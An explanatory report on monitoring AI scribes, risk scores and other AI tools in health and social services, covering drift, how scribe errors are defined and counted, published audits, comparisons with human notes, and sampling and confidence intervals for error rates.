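# Monitoring AI tools in health and social services: errors, feedback and outcomes

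## What is monitored once an AI tool is in use

Hospitals, GP surgeries, councils and welfare agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to write case notes, estimate risk, sort requests and answer clients. Monitoring means checking, once such a tool is in daily use, whether it still runs, how often it gets things wrong and whether anyone is better off for it. It continues for as long as the tool is used and has to cover whoever uses the service, whereas a test before purchase takes weeks and uses a chosen set of cases.

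### Four kinds of tool

An AI scribe records a consultation or meeting and drafts the note. Suppliers and the National Health Service (NHS) also call it ambient voice technology. In council social care, scribes transcribe assessment meetings and summarise them into standard templates (Meers, Leishman and Salter, 2026, *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools*). The social worker is supposed to read and correct the draft before it enters the record. Some mistakes are easy to spot. The charity CARE, summarising research by the Ada Lovelace Institute, mentions drafts about "fishfingers or flies or trees" where a child had talked about parents fighting. Other mistakes look plausible, such as a draft that recorded suicidal thoughts the client had never mentioned.

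A risk score is a model's numerical estimate of how likely a person is to suffer or cause a given outcome. *AI Monitoring*, a post from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, describes a model that identifies heart failure patients likely to return to hospital after discharge, so that staff can step in early.

Triage and decision-support tools recommend what should happen to a person next. Timothy Keyes, a data scientist at the American hospital group Stanford Health Care, describes one in his talk *Trust but verify* (2025). A language model compares a patient's notes with the criteria for a specialist appointment, then gives a recommendation and the evidence for it. A clinician decides whether to make the referral.

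A chatbot deals with clients directly. *AI in Local Government* (Fenning, 2026), a review of 101 published case studies, describes a voice chatbot that Richmond and Wandsworth councils in London use to phone residents who are waiting for support and check how they are. No member of staff reads the chatbot's output before the resident hears it, so nobody can correct it first.

### How widely services use them

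Scribes have spread fastest. Derksen, Yekezare and colleagues (2026), in *Use of AI scribes in UK primary care*, surveyed 598 general practitioners (GPs) and found that 40% used a scribe and another 23% had previously used one. Current users ran it in 60% of their consultations on average, according to Barts Charity's *4 in 10 GPs use AI scribes despite concerns* (2026), which also quotes the lead author as saying that adoption was largely informal. If a practice does not know its doctors are using a scribe, it cannot monitor it. An earlier survey, *Ambient AI in primary care*, found that 14% of 1,003 GPs were using scribes in August 2025. The two samples differ, so the gap is a poor measure of growth, but use has probably risen.

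The figures for councils are less precise. Meers and colleagues wrote in 2026 that "dozens" of English authorities were piloting scribes. In early 2025, 85 local authorities were actively using one tool, according to Government Transformation's *Ada Lovelace Institute urges caution over AI scribe use in social care*. Fenning lists note-taking and transcription among the most common council uses of AI in April 2026. The Local Government Association's *State of the sector* (2025) found that 95% of responding councils were using or exploring some form of AI, but only a third of councils responded, and those with no AI use to report may have been the least likely to respond.

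### Why a test before adoption does not settle the matter

A test gives a result for one version of a tool, on one set of cases, with one group of staff, and all of these change over time.

Monitoring covers a tool's inputs. A change in a tool's inputs, behaviour or accuracy after it enters use is called drift. The NHS's *Monitoring the safety and effectiveness of digital technologies*, guidance for organisations that adopt such tools, distinguishes two forms. In data drift, the people or records differ from those in the training data, for instance because the local population has aged. In concept drift, the link between the inputs and what the tool is meant to predict changes. For example, a tool that diagnoses Covid-19 from symptoms gets worse when a new variant brings different symptoms, even if the patients are similar to those seen before.

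The tool itself changes too. A hospital that trains its own model decides when to retrain it, but Keyes points out that the supplier of a rented large language model updates and retires versions on its own schedule. Stanford therefore keeps sets of test cases that clinicians have labelled and runs each new model on them before switching. A faulty update could reach many sites at once if they all use the same supplier. NHS England Midlands, for example, has chosen Heidi Healthcare as its sole scribe supplier, as Robinson (2026) reports in *Bringing AI-Powered Voice Technology to NHS Frontline Care*.

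Staff also change how they use a tool. Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), most of them Google employees, argue in *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* that users' prompts and expectations keep changing well after the initial learning period. With an AI scribe, staff are likely to check drafts less carefully over time. A social worker who read every line in the first month may be skimming by the sixth, and more of the tool's errors then end up in the record, even if the tool itself hasn't changed.

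Error rates can also differ between groups of clients. GPs in *Ambient AI in primary care* reported errors most often in consultations with several people present, with complicated histories or in languages other than English. A supplier's test on simple two-person conversations in English is therefore a weak guide to a clinic where half the patients bring an interpreter. An overall error rate doesn't show these differences, a point that *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) makes about ethnic groups. For example, if 4% of notes contain an error for nine-tenths of clients and 14% do for the remaining tenth, the overall rate looks acceptable at 5%.

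### Integrity, performance and impact

*Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) sets out the framework that Stanford Health Care uses, which covers integrity, performance and impact. Monitoring integrity means checking whether the system is running as built, including whether the tool finds its input and the output reaches the right place on time. Monitoring performance means checking whether the outputs are right, and monitoring impact means checking whether clinicians or patients benefit. IHI adds user adoption, meaning whether staff use the tool as intended, because even an accurate tool has no effect if everyone ignores it.

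A hypothetical council illustrates how much the answers can differ. It employs 108 children's social workers, each with 16 families, and gives them all an AI scribe. Over the following months, eight leave and the council does not replace them.

*Integrity.* In one month the remaining 100 record 2,000 meetings, and 1,990 drafts arrive in the correct case file within fifteen minutes. The other ten fail with an error message, and staff write those notes by hand. The scribe passes this check, which would catch an outage or a software change that sent drafts to the wrong file. It would not catch an error like the fishfingers, because a nonsensical draft can still arrive on time.

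*Performance.* Reviewers compare 200 randomly chosen drafts with the recordings and find that 10 (5%) contain an error that could mislead a later reader. This is below the 10% limit the council had set, so the scribe passes again.

*Impact.* Each social worker spends three fewer hours a week on writing. That saves 300 hours a week across the service, roughly the working time of the eight social workers who left. The remaining staff have taken on the families those eight worked with. Each worker spends nine hours a week with families, the same as before the launch, so total contact has fallen from 972 hours a week to 900, and the average family's share has fallen from about 34 minutes to 31. The scribe has reduced writing time, but if the council bought it to give families more time, it has failed so far.

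Fenning, whose research ended in February 2026, found no evidence that AI had affected the number of council jobs. In November, Eichler (2026) reported in *Worcestershire council eyes AI as 22 social care roles face axe* that an AI tool could help replace posts that Worcestershire was cutting. In focus groups for the Nuffield Trust's *How are GPs using AI?*, GPs said they mostly used the time AI saved to rest and cut overtime, while policymakers had hoped for more appointments.

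Councils often measure the hours an AI tool saves but not its effects on care. Most of the local evaluations that the Ada Lovelace Institute looked at concentrated on productivity and measured effects on care less consistently, according to Government Transformation. Healthwatch Kingston's *What do patients think about the use of AI scribes at appointments?* (2026) quotes the Nuffield Trust as saying that in the NHS there is "very little understanding of the outcomes (what those minutes enable)".

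### Stating the intended purpose

The intended purpose is the change for clients, staff or the service that justified adopting the tool, stated specifically enough to test. "Save time" is too vague because it doesn't specify whose time or how much, and the invented council would have achieved it while leaving its families worse off. *How Microsoft AI Can Save 225,000 Social Care Hours Annually* (Potter, 2026) gives Lancashire County Council's expected gain in hours and also mentions more face-to-face time with residents. Of these two benefits, residents could notice only the extra face-to-face time, which needs its own figure.

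"More time with families and no loss of accuracy in the record" is much better, because it names a benefit and rules out buying that benefit with worse notes. To make it testable the council has to say who should benefit, by how much, by when, and compared with what. For example:

> Six months after launch, families whose social workers use the scribe get at least ten more minutes a week with them than families served by similar teams without it. The share of scribe records with a serious error is no more than two percentage points higher than the share of handwritten records with one.

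Counting minutes per family, not per social worker, reveals the loss that the nine-hour figure did not show. The date stops the trial from continuing until a good month turns up. The comparison with similar teams matters because contact time might have changed anyway, through staff departures or a rise in referrals. The two-point margin is necessary because no sample of records can prove that there was no loss at all, so the council must decide in advance how much loss it would tolerate.

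The council also has to set up the comparison early, because once every team has the scribe, there are no similar teams without it to compare against. Handwritten notes usually have no recording to check them against, so the council would need to record some meetings, with consent, where the social worker writes the note unaided.

A tool's purpose can legitimately concern staff. Doctors going home earlier counts as a success if a GP practice adopted an AI scribe to reduce overtime, but as a failure if it wanted more appointments. The purpose therefore has to be written down before the results come in, or any result can be presented as the intended one. Social Work Today reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute wants stronger expectations on councils to define intended outcomes when they buy AI tools.

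### Reading the numbers

Any judgement about accuracy needs a ground truth, the best available record of what was correct or what happened. For a scribe, this is the recording. For the heart failure model, it is whether the patient came back to hospital, which nobody knows until later. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* notes that ground truth in clinical settings is often late or impossible to get. Organisations then use substitutes. Stanford tracks how often clinicians disagree with its referral tool, which is informative but misses errors that the clinician and the tool both make.

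Sensitivity and specificity describe how well a tool separates cases from non-cases. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the tool flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged. Staff care most about how often a flag is right, which also depends on the base rate, or how common the outcome is among the people the tool scores. The table uses invented figures for a model with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity, applied to 1,000 patients in each of two hospitals.

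| | Hospital A (base rate 5%) | Hospital B (base rate 20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who return to hospital | 50 | 200 |
| Correct flags (80% of these) | 40 | 160 |
| Patients who do not return | 950 | 800 |
| False flags (20% of these) | 190 | 160 |
| Share of flags that are right | 40 of 230, or 17% | 160 of 320, or 50% |

Both hospitals use the same model. In A, five out of six flags are wrong simply because so many more patients could set off a false one.

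IHI describes a similar problem in its real example. The heart failure model ranked patients reasonably well and had passed on its main measure, the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who returned had a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not. But when the oversight committee asked how often a high-risk flag was correct, it learned that most were wrong. A team that gets ten alerts in a week and sees one or two of those patients return will soon stop reading the alerts. Likewise, even a good check for rare errors in a scribe's notes can raise mostly false alarms.

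The council's reviewers found errors in 10 of 200 drafts, a rate of 5%, but by chance another 200 might have contained 6, or 15. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated so that, if reviewers drew many such samples, about 95 in 100 of the ranges would contain the true rate. For 10 in 200, it runs from about 3% to 9%. The whole range is below the council's 10% limit, so the pass is justified. If the reviewers had read only 20 drafts and found an error in one, the rate would still have been 5%, but the interval would have run from about 1% to 24%, and the council could not have said whether the scribe met its limit. The interval accounts only for chance in which drafts the reviewers drew. If two reviewers would disagree about what counts as an error, the interval understates the uncertainty.

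## Defining an error and counting it

The invented council's reviewers found errors in 5% of drafts, counting only errors that could mislead a later reader. The rate would have been higher if they had also counted wrong dates and sentences under the wrong heading. Reviewers who share a definition still apply it differently. Bergman and colleagues (2026) asked ten clinicians whether flagged errors in notes were genuine. According to *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), their agreement was 0.24, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

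An error rate depends on how errors are counted as much as on the tool. Evaluators have to decide which discrepancies are errors, how much inference to allow in a draft, how serious an error must be to count, and what to divide the total by.

### Which discrepancies count

Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, tested two commercial scribes on scripts based on real consultations. They sorted the errors into four classes, which Fox and colleagues also use. The social care examples below are invented.

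| Class | Example from Biro and colleagues | Social care example |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | An ear examination with no mention of which ear | A child's remark that she is afraid to go home is missing |
| Addition | A drug "to help with flare ups" when the patient had mentioned no recent ones | A support plan that nobody discussed |
| Wrong output | The wrong test linked to a contrast agent | The uncle's drinking attributed to the father |
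| Irrelevant or misplaced text | A long passage on steroid injections that didn't matter | An eviction notice under "hobbies" |

A fabrication is an addition with no support in the source.

The boundary between omission and misplaced text is less clear than the table suggests. If a patient's penicillin allergy appears in the history but not in the allergy section, some audits count an omission, because a reader who opens only the allergy section will miss it. Fox and colleagues count the fact as present if it appears anywhere in the note. They had an AI model re-examine 40 suspected omissions that their method had rejected, and it attributed 10 of the rejections to this rule.

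It is harder to decide whether an inference counts as an error. For example, a patient describes burning stomach pain after meals and months of daily ibuprofen, the doctor never names a diagnosis, and the scribe writes "likely peptic ulcer disease". Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Literal Summarization*, accept this as sound clinical reasoning. They would count it as a fabrication if the scribe recorded a family history of diabetes when the patient had said there was none. They used an AI judge, a language model that grades another tool's output, to check notes from 100 consultations. When the judge had to flag everything that nobody had explicitly said, the average hallucination rate was 35.2%. When it accepted reasonable inferences, the rate fell to 9.1%, close to the 10.4% that human annotators found.

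The second judge also had a medical reference database and could look for evidence in every section of the note, so the definition alone doesn't explain the drop. Vachhani and colleagues work for Augnito, which sells clinical documentation software and benefits from the lower figure. They reasonably argue that if evaluators penalise every inference, suppliers will build scribes that leave out things a competent doctor would write down. But a note with an unspoken diagnosis may record a judgement that no clinician made. Fox and colleagues point out that Australia's regulator treats a scribe that produces such a diagnosis as a medical device but exempts one that only transcribes.

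Social work has fewer standard inferences. If a mother says "I can't cope with him this week" and the scribe's draft reads "mother is unable to meet the child's needs", the draft contains an assessment that only the social worker should make. A council would be wise to count that as an error even if the social worker later agrees with the assessment.

Reviewers also need to decide what to check the draft against. A recording is usually the best reference, but catching an interpreter's errors takes a reviewer who understands the patient's own words. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* reports that, in simulated consultations containing 20 interpreter errors, one scribe carried 11 of them into its notes and another carried 12. A reviewer who compared those notes only with the interpreter's English would have missed these errors.

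### Severity and the denominator

In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) asked physicians at a Californian health system to check scribe drafts from their own clinics. The physicians graded each type of error from 0 (negligible risk) to 5 (potential for serious and imminent harm). They gave a 2 for listing a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's, a 4 for falsely stating that the patient had diabetes, and a 5 for leaving out a discussion of a CT scan.

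Of the 356 notes, 32% raised some concern and 5.3% contained a serious error, graded 4 or 5. Taylor and colleagues call the notes generally high quality because 94.7% had no serious error, but a critic could cite the same survey to say that almost a third had something wrong with them. Each physician relied on personal judgement, so one might have graded an error 3 that another would have graded 4.

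The denominator can change a figure even more. In a study by Asgari and colleagues (2025), which Fox and colleagues describe as affiliated with a supplier, 50 doctors labelled 12,999 sentences from AI-written notes and found hallucinations in 1.47% of them. The omission rate was 3.45%, but this was a share of the sentences in the transcript, because a missing fact has no sentence in the note.

At a rate of 1.47% per sentence, about 36% of 30-sentence notes would contain at least one hallucination if errors fell at random. Errors tend to cluster in bad notes, so the true share would be lower, but still far above 1.47%. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* (Menz, Scarfo and colleagues, 2026) counts errors per data point instead, and reports that a scribe with video got 46 of 2,160 data points wrong, or 2%. Comparing that rate with one per sentence or per note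 requires knowing how many data points each note contains.

Audits rarely measure the share of clients affected by errors, though clients may care most about this figure. Suppose 5% of a council's drafts contain a misleading error, errors fall at random, and a family has ten recorded meetings in a year. The family then has about a 40% chance of having at least one misleading draft written about them. An error rate per note is convenient for checking a scribe, but it understates the share of people who have an error somewhere in their file.

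### A census of three scribes

In their August 2026 census, Fox and colleagues are unusually open about how they counted. They ran 142 consultations through three unnamed commercial scribes and collected 565 notes. In 57 of the consultations, UK clinicians saw actors playing patients. Another 45 came from a set of simulated American visits, and the team wrote the remaining 40.

An AI model, Claude Opus 5, searched every note twelve times. Eleven searches each looked for a particular kind of failure, and one looked for anything else. The model proposed 13,678 candidate errors, and filtering by its own importance ratings left 5,898. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, a model from a different company, then compared each candidate with the full note and transcript, with instructions to refute it if they could defend doing so. A third model settled disagreements, and 618 candidates remained.

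At least one verified failure appeared in 177 of the 565 notes (31.3%, 95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%). Several searches could find the same mistake, so the 618 findings correspond to roughly 265 distinct errors. The rate per note avoids this double counting because each note counts once, whether it has one finding or eighteen.

Some of the failures could plainly affect care:

- In a telephone consultation, the clinician said aloud that they would normally examine the patient at this point but couldn't. The note contained a physical examination section describing the patient's rash.
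- A clinician told a patient to take up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day. The note gave half that dose.
- A patient with chest pain gave an inaudible answer to a question about allergies. The note listed a definite aspirin allergy, which could lead staff to withhold aspirin during a suspected heart attack.
- A clinician proposed a thumb splint, immediately changed their mind and chose a wrist brace. The note had the thumb splint as "applied".

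Fox and colleagues gave the scribes no patient records, although many scribes in real use can take a patient's name, sex and appointment date from one. Without that information, the scribes often made it up. One patient whose name was inaudible became "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy drug. Excluding invented identities and calendar dates lowers the rate to 24.8% of notes. Fox and colleagues warn against treating this as the rate for a scribe connected to a record, because a record might not prevent all of the excluded errors and might prevent some that were counted.

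Two clinicians checked samples of the findings without knowing which ones the AI models had verified. A physician co-author upheld 20 of 21 verified findings, and an independent clinician upheld 12 of 12. But they also saw 13 candidates that the models had rated important and then refuted, and judged all 13 to be real errors. The models' standard was evidently stricter than the clinicians'. The clinicians may also have been inclined to accept whatever they were shown. They rejected only one of the 46 items, and the samples contained no planted false errors to test for this.

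These checks covered 33 of the 618 verified findings, too few to measure precisely how many are genuine. The census also leaves out any error that all twelve searches missed, and nobody examined the 7,780 candidates that the importance filter removed. All the consultations were recorded simulations or written scenarios, in English, and real ones are longer and messier. The census cannot rank the three products, because one received written transcripts and produced two notes per consultation, while the other two received audio.

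The lead author, Sebastian Fox, is chief executive of Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI, according to McKay in *Composo Secures $2M to Help Enterprises Evaluate AI Applications*. ZenML, which keeps a database of AI case studies, describes healthcare as a particular focus of the company. The paper discloses that its authors build evaluation tools commercially and says they used none of their own products for the measurements. Still, a company that sells evaluation tools gains if buyers worry about errors and how suppliers count them. The team has published its prompts, findings and code, so others can repeat the method, but it has not published the notes or product names they would need to recalculate the figures for each product.

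### Changing only the instruction

Fox and colleagues then tested their own method by having Claude Opus 5 again review the 1,295 candidate errors in 115 of the notes, with the same evidence and settings but a different instruction.

Under the original, strict instruction, the model had to reject any candidate error it was uncertain about or could defend as a paraphrase, a documentation convention, a justified inference or clinically immaterial. Under the lenient one, it had to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, even if the point was minor or arguable, which held the scribes to a much higher standard.

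| Reviewer and instruction | Candidates verified | Notes with at least one verified error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both models with a tiebreak, strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

Changing the instruction raised the number of verified candidates from 121 to 1,023. No candidate that passed the strict review failed the lenient one. The share verified rose most for misplaced text, from 4.3% in the strict review to 88.5% in the lenient one. Reviewers can easily excuse a sentence under the wrong heading, but most would still want to move it.

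Given the same strict instruction, GPT-5.5 flagged about twice as many notes as Claude Opus 5. Combining the two with a tiebreak changed the share of candidates verified by only one percentage point compared with using Claude alone. An audit with several AI reviewers may therefore depend mainly on the wording of one prompt.

The figures of 9.3% and 79.0% are shares of a list of suspected errors, not error rates for the scribes. The last column is closer to an error rate, and it ranges from 28% to nearly 97% for the same notes, depending on the standard. Fox and colleagues do not claim that either end is correct. The strict standard is useful for estimating, for example, how often there is an error that nobody could reasonably dispute, and the lenient one for estimating how often a careful colleague would want to change something.

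Human reviewers may also miss errors. In a supplier's study cited by Fox and colleagues, a calibrated automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of AI notes, while clinicians working unaided found errors in 6.2% of the same notes.

### Why published audits disagree

Most audits report that omissions are the most common error, but they differ widely on how dominant omissions are.

| Audit | Omissions as a share of all errors |
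|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues, product A | 83% |
| Biro and colleagues, product B | 54% |
| Anderson and colleagues | 76.3% |
| Kernberg and colleagues | 86.3% |
| Fox and colleagues | 23.1% |

Some of the variation is real, since the same reviewers checked both of Biro's products and the products still differed by 29 percentage points. Methods probably explain much of the rest. In *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings*, Kernberg, Gold and Mohan (2024) had two clinical experts list everything each note should contain and then scored the notes against that list, which is a good way to find omissions. The study also tested ChatGPT-4 working from transcripts, not a commercial scribe.

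Fox's panel leaned the opposite way, verifying 24.6% of suspected fabrications but only 6.1% of suspected omissions. A reviewer can check a fabrication by searching the transcript, but for an omission must judge whether the fact belonged in the note at all, and a model told to refute suspected errors will often find a reason why it didn't. The low share of 23.1% is therefore weak evidence that these scribes omit less than others.

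A share of errors can also mislead by itself. If a scribe makes eight omissions and two other errors, omissions are 80% of the total. If an update adds ten fabrications and the eight omissions remain, the omission share falls to 40%. Someone following only that share would think the scribe had improved, when it had got worse. The share of notes with an omission avoids this problem. Taylor and colleagues found omissions in 18% of notes, and Fox and colleagues in 15.4%. The similarity could be a coincidence, because one figure came from doctors checking their own notes, typically within hours of the visit, and the other from AI models told to be sceptical.

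Other audits record only whether each type of error occurred. Ha and colleagues (2025) compared six scribes in *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* and ticked a box if an error type occurred at least once. All six received a tick for omissions or deleted words and an overall rating of good or excellent for their notes. Readers cannot tell from the ticks whether a scribe dropped one word or regularly lost half the history.

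Suppliers' figures need the same scrutiny. One supplier published a score of 90.2% for capturing information, but Fox and colleagues point out that the supplier counted missing information as a defect only if the gap was major or critical. NHS England's guidance, as they summarise it, requires organisations to obtain the supplier's rate of errors and omissions and to audit their own documentation, but it sets no standard for producing the rate. A buyer therefore needs the supplier's definitions, severity threshold, denominator and reviewing instructions along with the rate, and cannot compare two suppliers' rates without them.

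A buyer could also run Fox's method on its own consultations. The AI processing for all 565 notes cost about $530. But the method sends complete transcripts and notes to two AI companies, so a hospital or council would need data protection approval first.

### The human baseline

The census does not include notes written by clinicians, so it cannot show whether a scribe makes records better or worse. A verified failure in a third of AI notes would be alarming if a tenth of clinicians' own notes contained one, but encouraging if half did.

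Staff notes contain errors. In *Lost in transcription*, Treloar, Ting and colleagues (2025) filmed 135 surgical ward rounds at two Australian hospitals and compared the discussions with the notes that junior doctors wrote. Of 1,230 points that could seriously affect a patient's progress or discharge, the notes omitted 28.3% and got 4.1% wrong. One patient said she still felt nauseous, but her note read "Denies nausea or vomiting". The most accurate junior doctor recorded 88.9% of the important points correctly and the least accurate 35.5%, so a baseline drawn from one or two members of staff could be very inaccurate.

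*Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation* (Weiner, Flanagan and colleagues, 2024) compared 49 clinicians' notes from American primary care with transcripts of the visits. Nearly half the notes contained information the reviewers could not verify, and most left out issues that patients had raised. The researchers suspect that this is partly because templates fill in standard text. In an earlier study they cite, trained actors posed as patients in 105 visits, and the notes omitted 455 findings and contained 181 false ones.

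Checking notes against a transcript can overcount clinicians' errors, though. If a doctor sees a swollen knee and writes it down without mentioning it aloud, a reviewer working from the transcript will find no support for it. The same statement in an AI scribe's draft would be a fabrication, because the scribe could not have seen the knee. Reviewers who compare clinicians' notes with AI drafts need video, or a way to ask the clinician what they saw.

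Direct comparisons between AI and human notes have had mixed results. The largest, led by Ashok Reddy, used recordings of five staged primary care visits. Eleven AI scribes and 18 human note-takers wrote notes from the recordings, and 30 raters scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them. The University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) reports that human notes scored higher in every case. In a heart failure case, human notes averaged 38.4 out of 50 and AI notes 32.8, according to epocrates. The recordings included accents, background noise and a visit in which everyone wore masks, according to NEJM Clinician.

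*Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* found a small difference in the AI's favour. Across 18 pairs of notes from real outpatient appointments, the AI's notes averaged 37.06 out of 40 and the clinicians' notes 34.6. The AI's notes were more thorough and better organised but scored slightly lower for accuracy. At Groote Schuur Hospital in South Africa, *Accuracy and Safety of an AI Ambient Scribe* compared AI drafts with handwritten notes from 49 consultations. Moderate to severe fabrications, distortions and omissions were at least five times as common in the handwritten notes.

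The findings probably conflict partly because the human note-takers worked under different conditions. In Reddy's study they worked from recordings, with no patient to look after, while the clinicians at Groote Schuur wrote by hand during ordinary work. A service deciding whether to keep a scribe needs to compare the scribe's notes with those its own staff would write on a normal day.

The type of score also matters. Reddy's team and the outpatient trial both used versions of a questionnaire that rates qualities such as thoroughness and organisation, so a well-organised note with one dangerous dose can score highly. The questionnaire can also be unreliable. Fox and colleagues report that when two raters scored each of 220 emergency department notes in a 2017 study, the correlation between their scores was only 0.07.

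Even when raters only record whether a note contains an error, the error rate for AI notes is easier to interpret alongside the rate for notes written by people. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* (Palm, Manikantan and colleagues, 2025) compared AI and physician-written notes for the same consultations. Some of the researchers worked for Suki AI, which supplied the scribe. According to Fox and colleagues, raters reported hallucinations in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the physicians' notes. The gap was 11 percentage points, and the physicians' rate suggests that the definition of hallucination was broad. Without that rate, readers could take the 31% to mean that AI had made nearly a third of notes unsafe.

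### One batch of notes, three error rates

Suppose the council's reviewers compare 100 scribe drafts with recordings of the meetings and write down every discrepancy. They then sort the drafts by the worst problem in each:

| Worst problem in the draft | Drafts | Serious errors only | Any factual error | Anything to correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious error, such as a child's disclosure left out | 6 | Counts | Counts | Counts |
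| Minor factual error, such as the wrong school | 14 | | Counts | Counts |
| Misplaced text or an unstated inference | 22 | | | Counts |
| No problem | 58 | | | |
| **Error rate** | **100** | **6%** | **20%** | **42%** |

The same AI scribe has three different error rates, all correct, because each uses a different definition of an error. The first definition counts omissions, additions and wrong outputs only if they could change a decision about the family. The second counts every missing, added or incorrect fact that is relevant to the case. The third also counts text under the wrong heading and conclusions that nobody in the meeting expressed.

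Suppose the reviewers apply the same definitions to 100 notes that social workers wrote without the scribe, and find error rates of 9%, 31% and 38%. The scribe's rates are lower for serious errors and factual errors, but slightly higher when misplaced text and inferences also count. With only 100 notes in each group, the smaller differences could be due to chance.

If the council instead compared the supplier's 6% with its own 31% for handwritten notes, the scribe would seem to have cut errors by four-fifths. Comparing 42% with 9% would make the scribe seem nearly five times as bad as the staff. To avoid both mistakes, the council should write down its definition of an error before the review, with examples of borderline cases, and give the same instructions to reviewers of both kinds of note. The scribe's intended purpose sets a limit on serious errors, so the council should compare 6% with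 9% to decide whether the scribe has met that limit.

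## Sampling outputs and detecting change over time

The council now has a definition of an error, but its staff record 2,000 meetings a month, too many to check every draft. If a reviewer needs 45 minutes to compare a draft with its recording, checking them all would take 1,500 hours a month, the full working time of about ten people. Checking 100 would take 75 hours. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, based on interviews with 16 radiologists, found that resources were also a constraint in hospitals in both Europe and the United States.

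### Drawing a random sample

In a simple random sample, every output is equally likely to be selected. The council could number the month's meetings and have a computer pick 100. Taking the first 100 of the month is easier but risky, because one team may hold most of its meetings early in the month. Asking social workers to send in drafts is worse, since they would decide which mistakes the reviewers see.

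The list should include meetings for which the scribe produced nothing. *Artificial Intelligence for Detecting Pulmonary Embolisms via CT* reports the sensitivity of software that looks for blood clots in the lungs, but only for scans that the software analysed. The software failed to analyse 13 of 59 scans in the first audit and 6 of 46 in the second. When it skips a scan, it gives no warning of a clot, just as when it analyses a scan and misses one.

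Reviewers should also spread the sample across many staff, because drafts from one social worker tend to resemble each other. Suppose they take 20 drafts from each of five workers, and the correlation between drafts from the same worker is 0.05. The usual correction divides the sample size by 1 + (20 − 1) × 0.05, or 1.95, so the 100 drafts provide about as much information as 51 independent ones.

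The simplest 95% confidence interval for an error rate p, found in n outputs, is:

> p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

If reviewers find 10 errors in 100 drafts, the estimated error rate is 10%, with a 95% margin of error of 5.9 percentage points either way, or a range of roughly 4% to 16%. Halving the margin takes four times as many drafts.

The formula is unreliable when there are few errors. For 10 errors in 200 drafts, it gives an interval of 2% to 8%. A common correction is to add two errors and two correct outputs before calculating. This gives 12 errors in 204 drafts and an interval of about 3% to 9%, which the council used when it first checked its scribe.

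Small audits often look more informative than they are. In the study of blood clots, the software's sensitivity rose from 84.6% to 90.9% between the two audits, and the researchers suggested that the algorithm might be adapting to feedback. But the audits included so few scans that these percentages probably represent 11 of 13 clots and then 10 of 11. If so, the 95% confidence intervals would be 58% to 96% and 62% to 98%, and one more missed clot in the second audit would have turned the improvement into a decline.

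If reviewers find no errors in n checks, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n. This rule of three comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives the error rate at which only one sample in twenty would be free of errors. The simple formula is unsuitable here because it gives an interval of zero width, which would mean the tool never errs. After 100 drafts without an error, the rate could still be as high as 3%, or 60 faulty drafts a month at the council. For an error that could leave a child in danger, the council may want to rule out any rate above one in 1,000. That takes 3,000 error-free drafts, more than the scribe produces in a month.

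### Comparing groups of clients

Comparing two groups takes far more checks than estimating one rate. The number needed in each group is approximately:

> n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

To distinguish a 10% error rate in one group from 15% in another, reviewers need 683 outputs from each. This assumes a 5% chance of reporting a difference when none exists (z = 1.96) and 80% power, the chance of detecting a real difference (z = 0.84). With 100 outputs from each group, the power is only about 19%, so the audit would usually miss the difference.

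Suppose an interpreter takes part in a tenth of the council's meetings, or 200 a month. Even if reviewers checked every one, they would need more than three months to reach 683, and the supplier might update the scribe in that time. A larger gap, such as 10% versus 20%, takes only about 200 outputs per group to detect.

A random sample of 100 drafts would include only about ten from meetings with an interpreter. In a stratified sample, reviewers decide in advance how many drafts to draw from each group. If they check 150 from meetings with an interpreter and 150 from meetings without, they might find errors in 21 of the first group (14%) and 6 of the second (4%), a clear gap. But the pooled rate, 27 in 300 or 9%, overstates the council's error rate, because interpreted meetings make up half of the sample and only a tenth of the work. Weighting each group by its true share gives 0.1 × 14%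 + 0.9 × 4%, or 5%.

### Why flagged cases cannot give an error rate

A risk-based sample concentrates on outputs that are more likely to be wrong or would do more harm if they were. Reviewers find more errors per hour this way, but if they read only the drafts that an automated check has flagged, they cannot calculate an error rate.

Suppose the check flags 100 of the month's 2,000 drafts and reviewers find errors in 40 of them. Then 40% of the flags are right, but the error rate across all the drafts also depends on the other 1,900, which nobody has read. That rate is 2% if none of the 1,900 has an error and nearly 7% if 95 of them do.

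The Royal College of Radiologists (2026), in *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices*, describes two audits of a tool that looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. In the simpler audit, staff review every X-ray that the AI flagged. This gives only the share of flags that are correct. In the fuller audit, staff compare the AI's findings with all the radiologists' reports and examine the disagreements. This also gives sensitivity and specificity, but a collapsed lung that both the AI and the radiologist missed counts as a correct negative.

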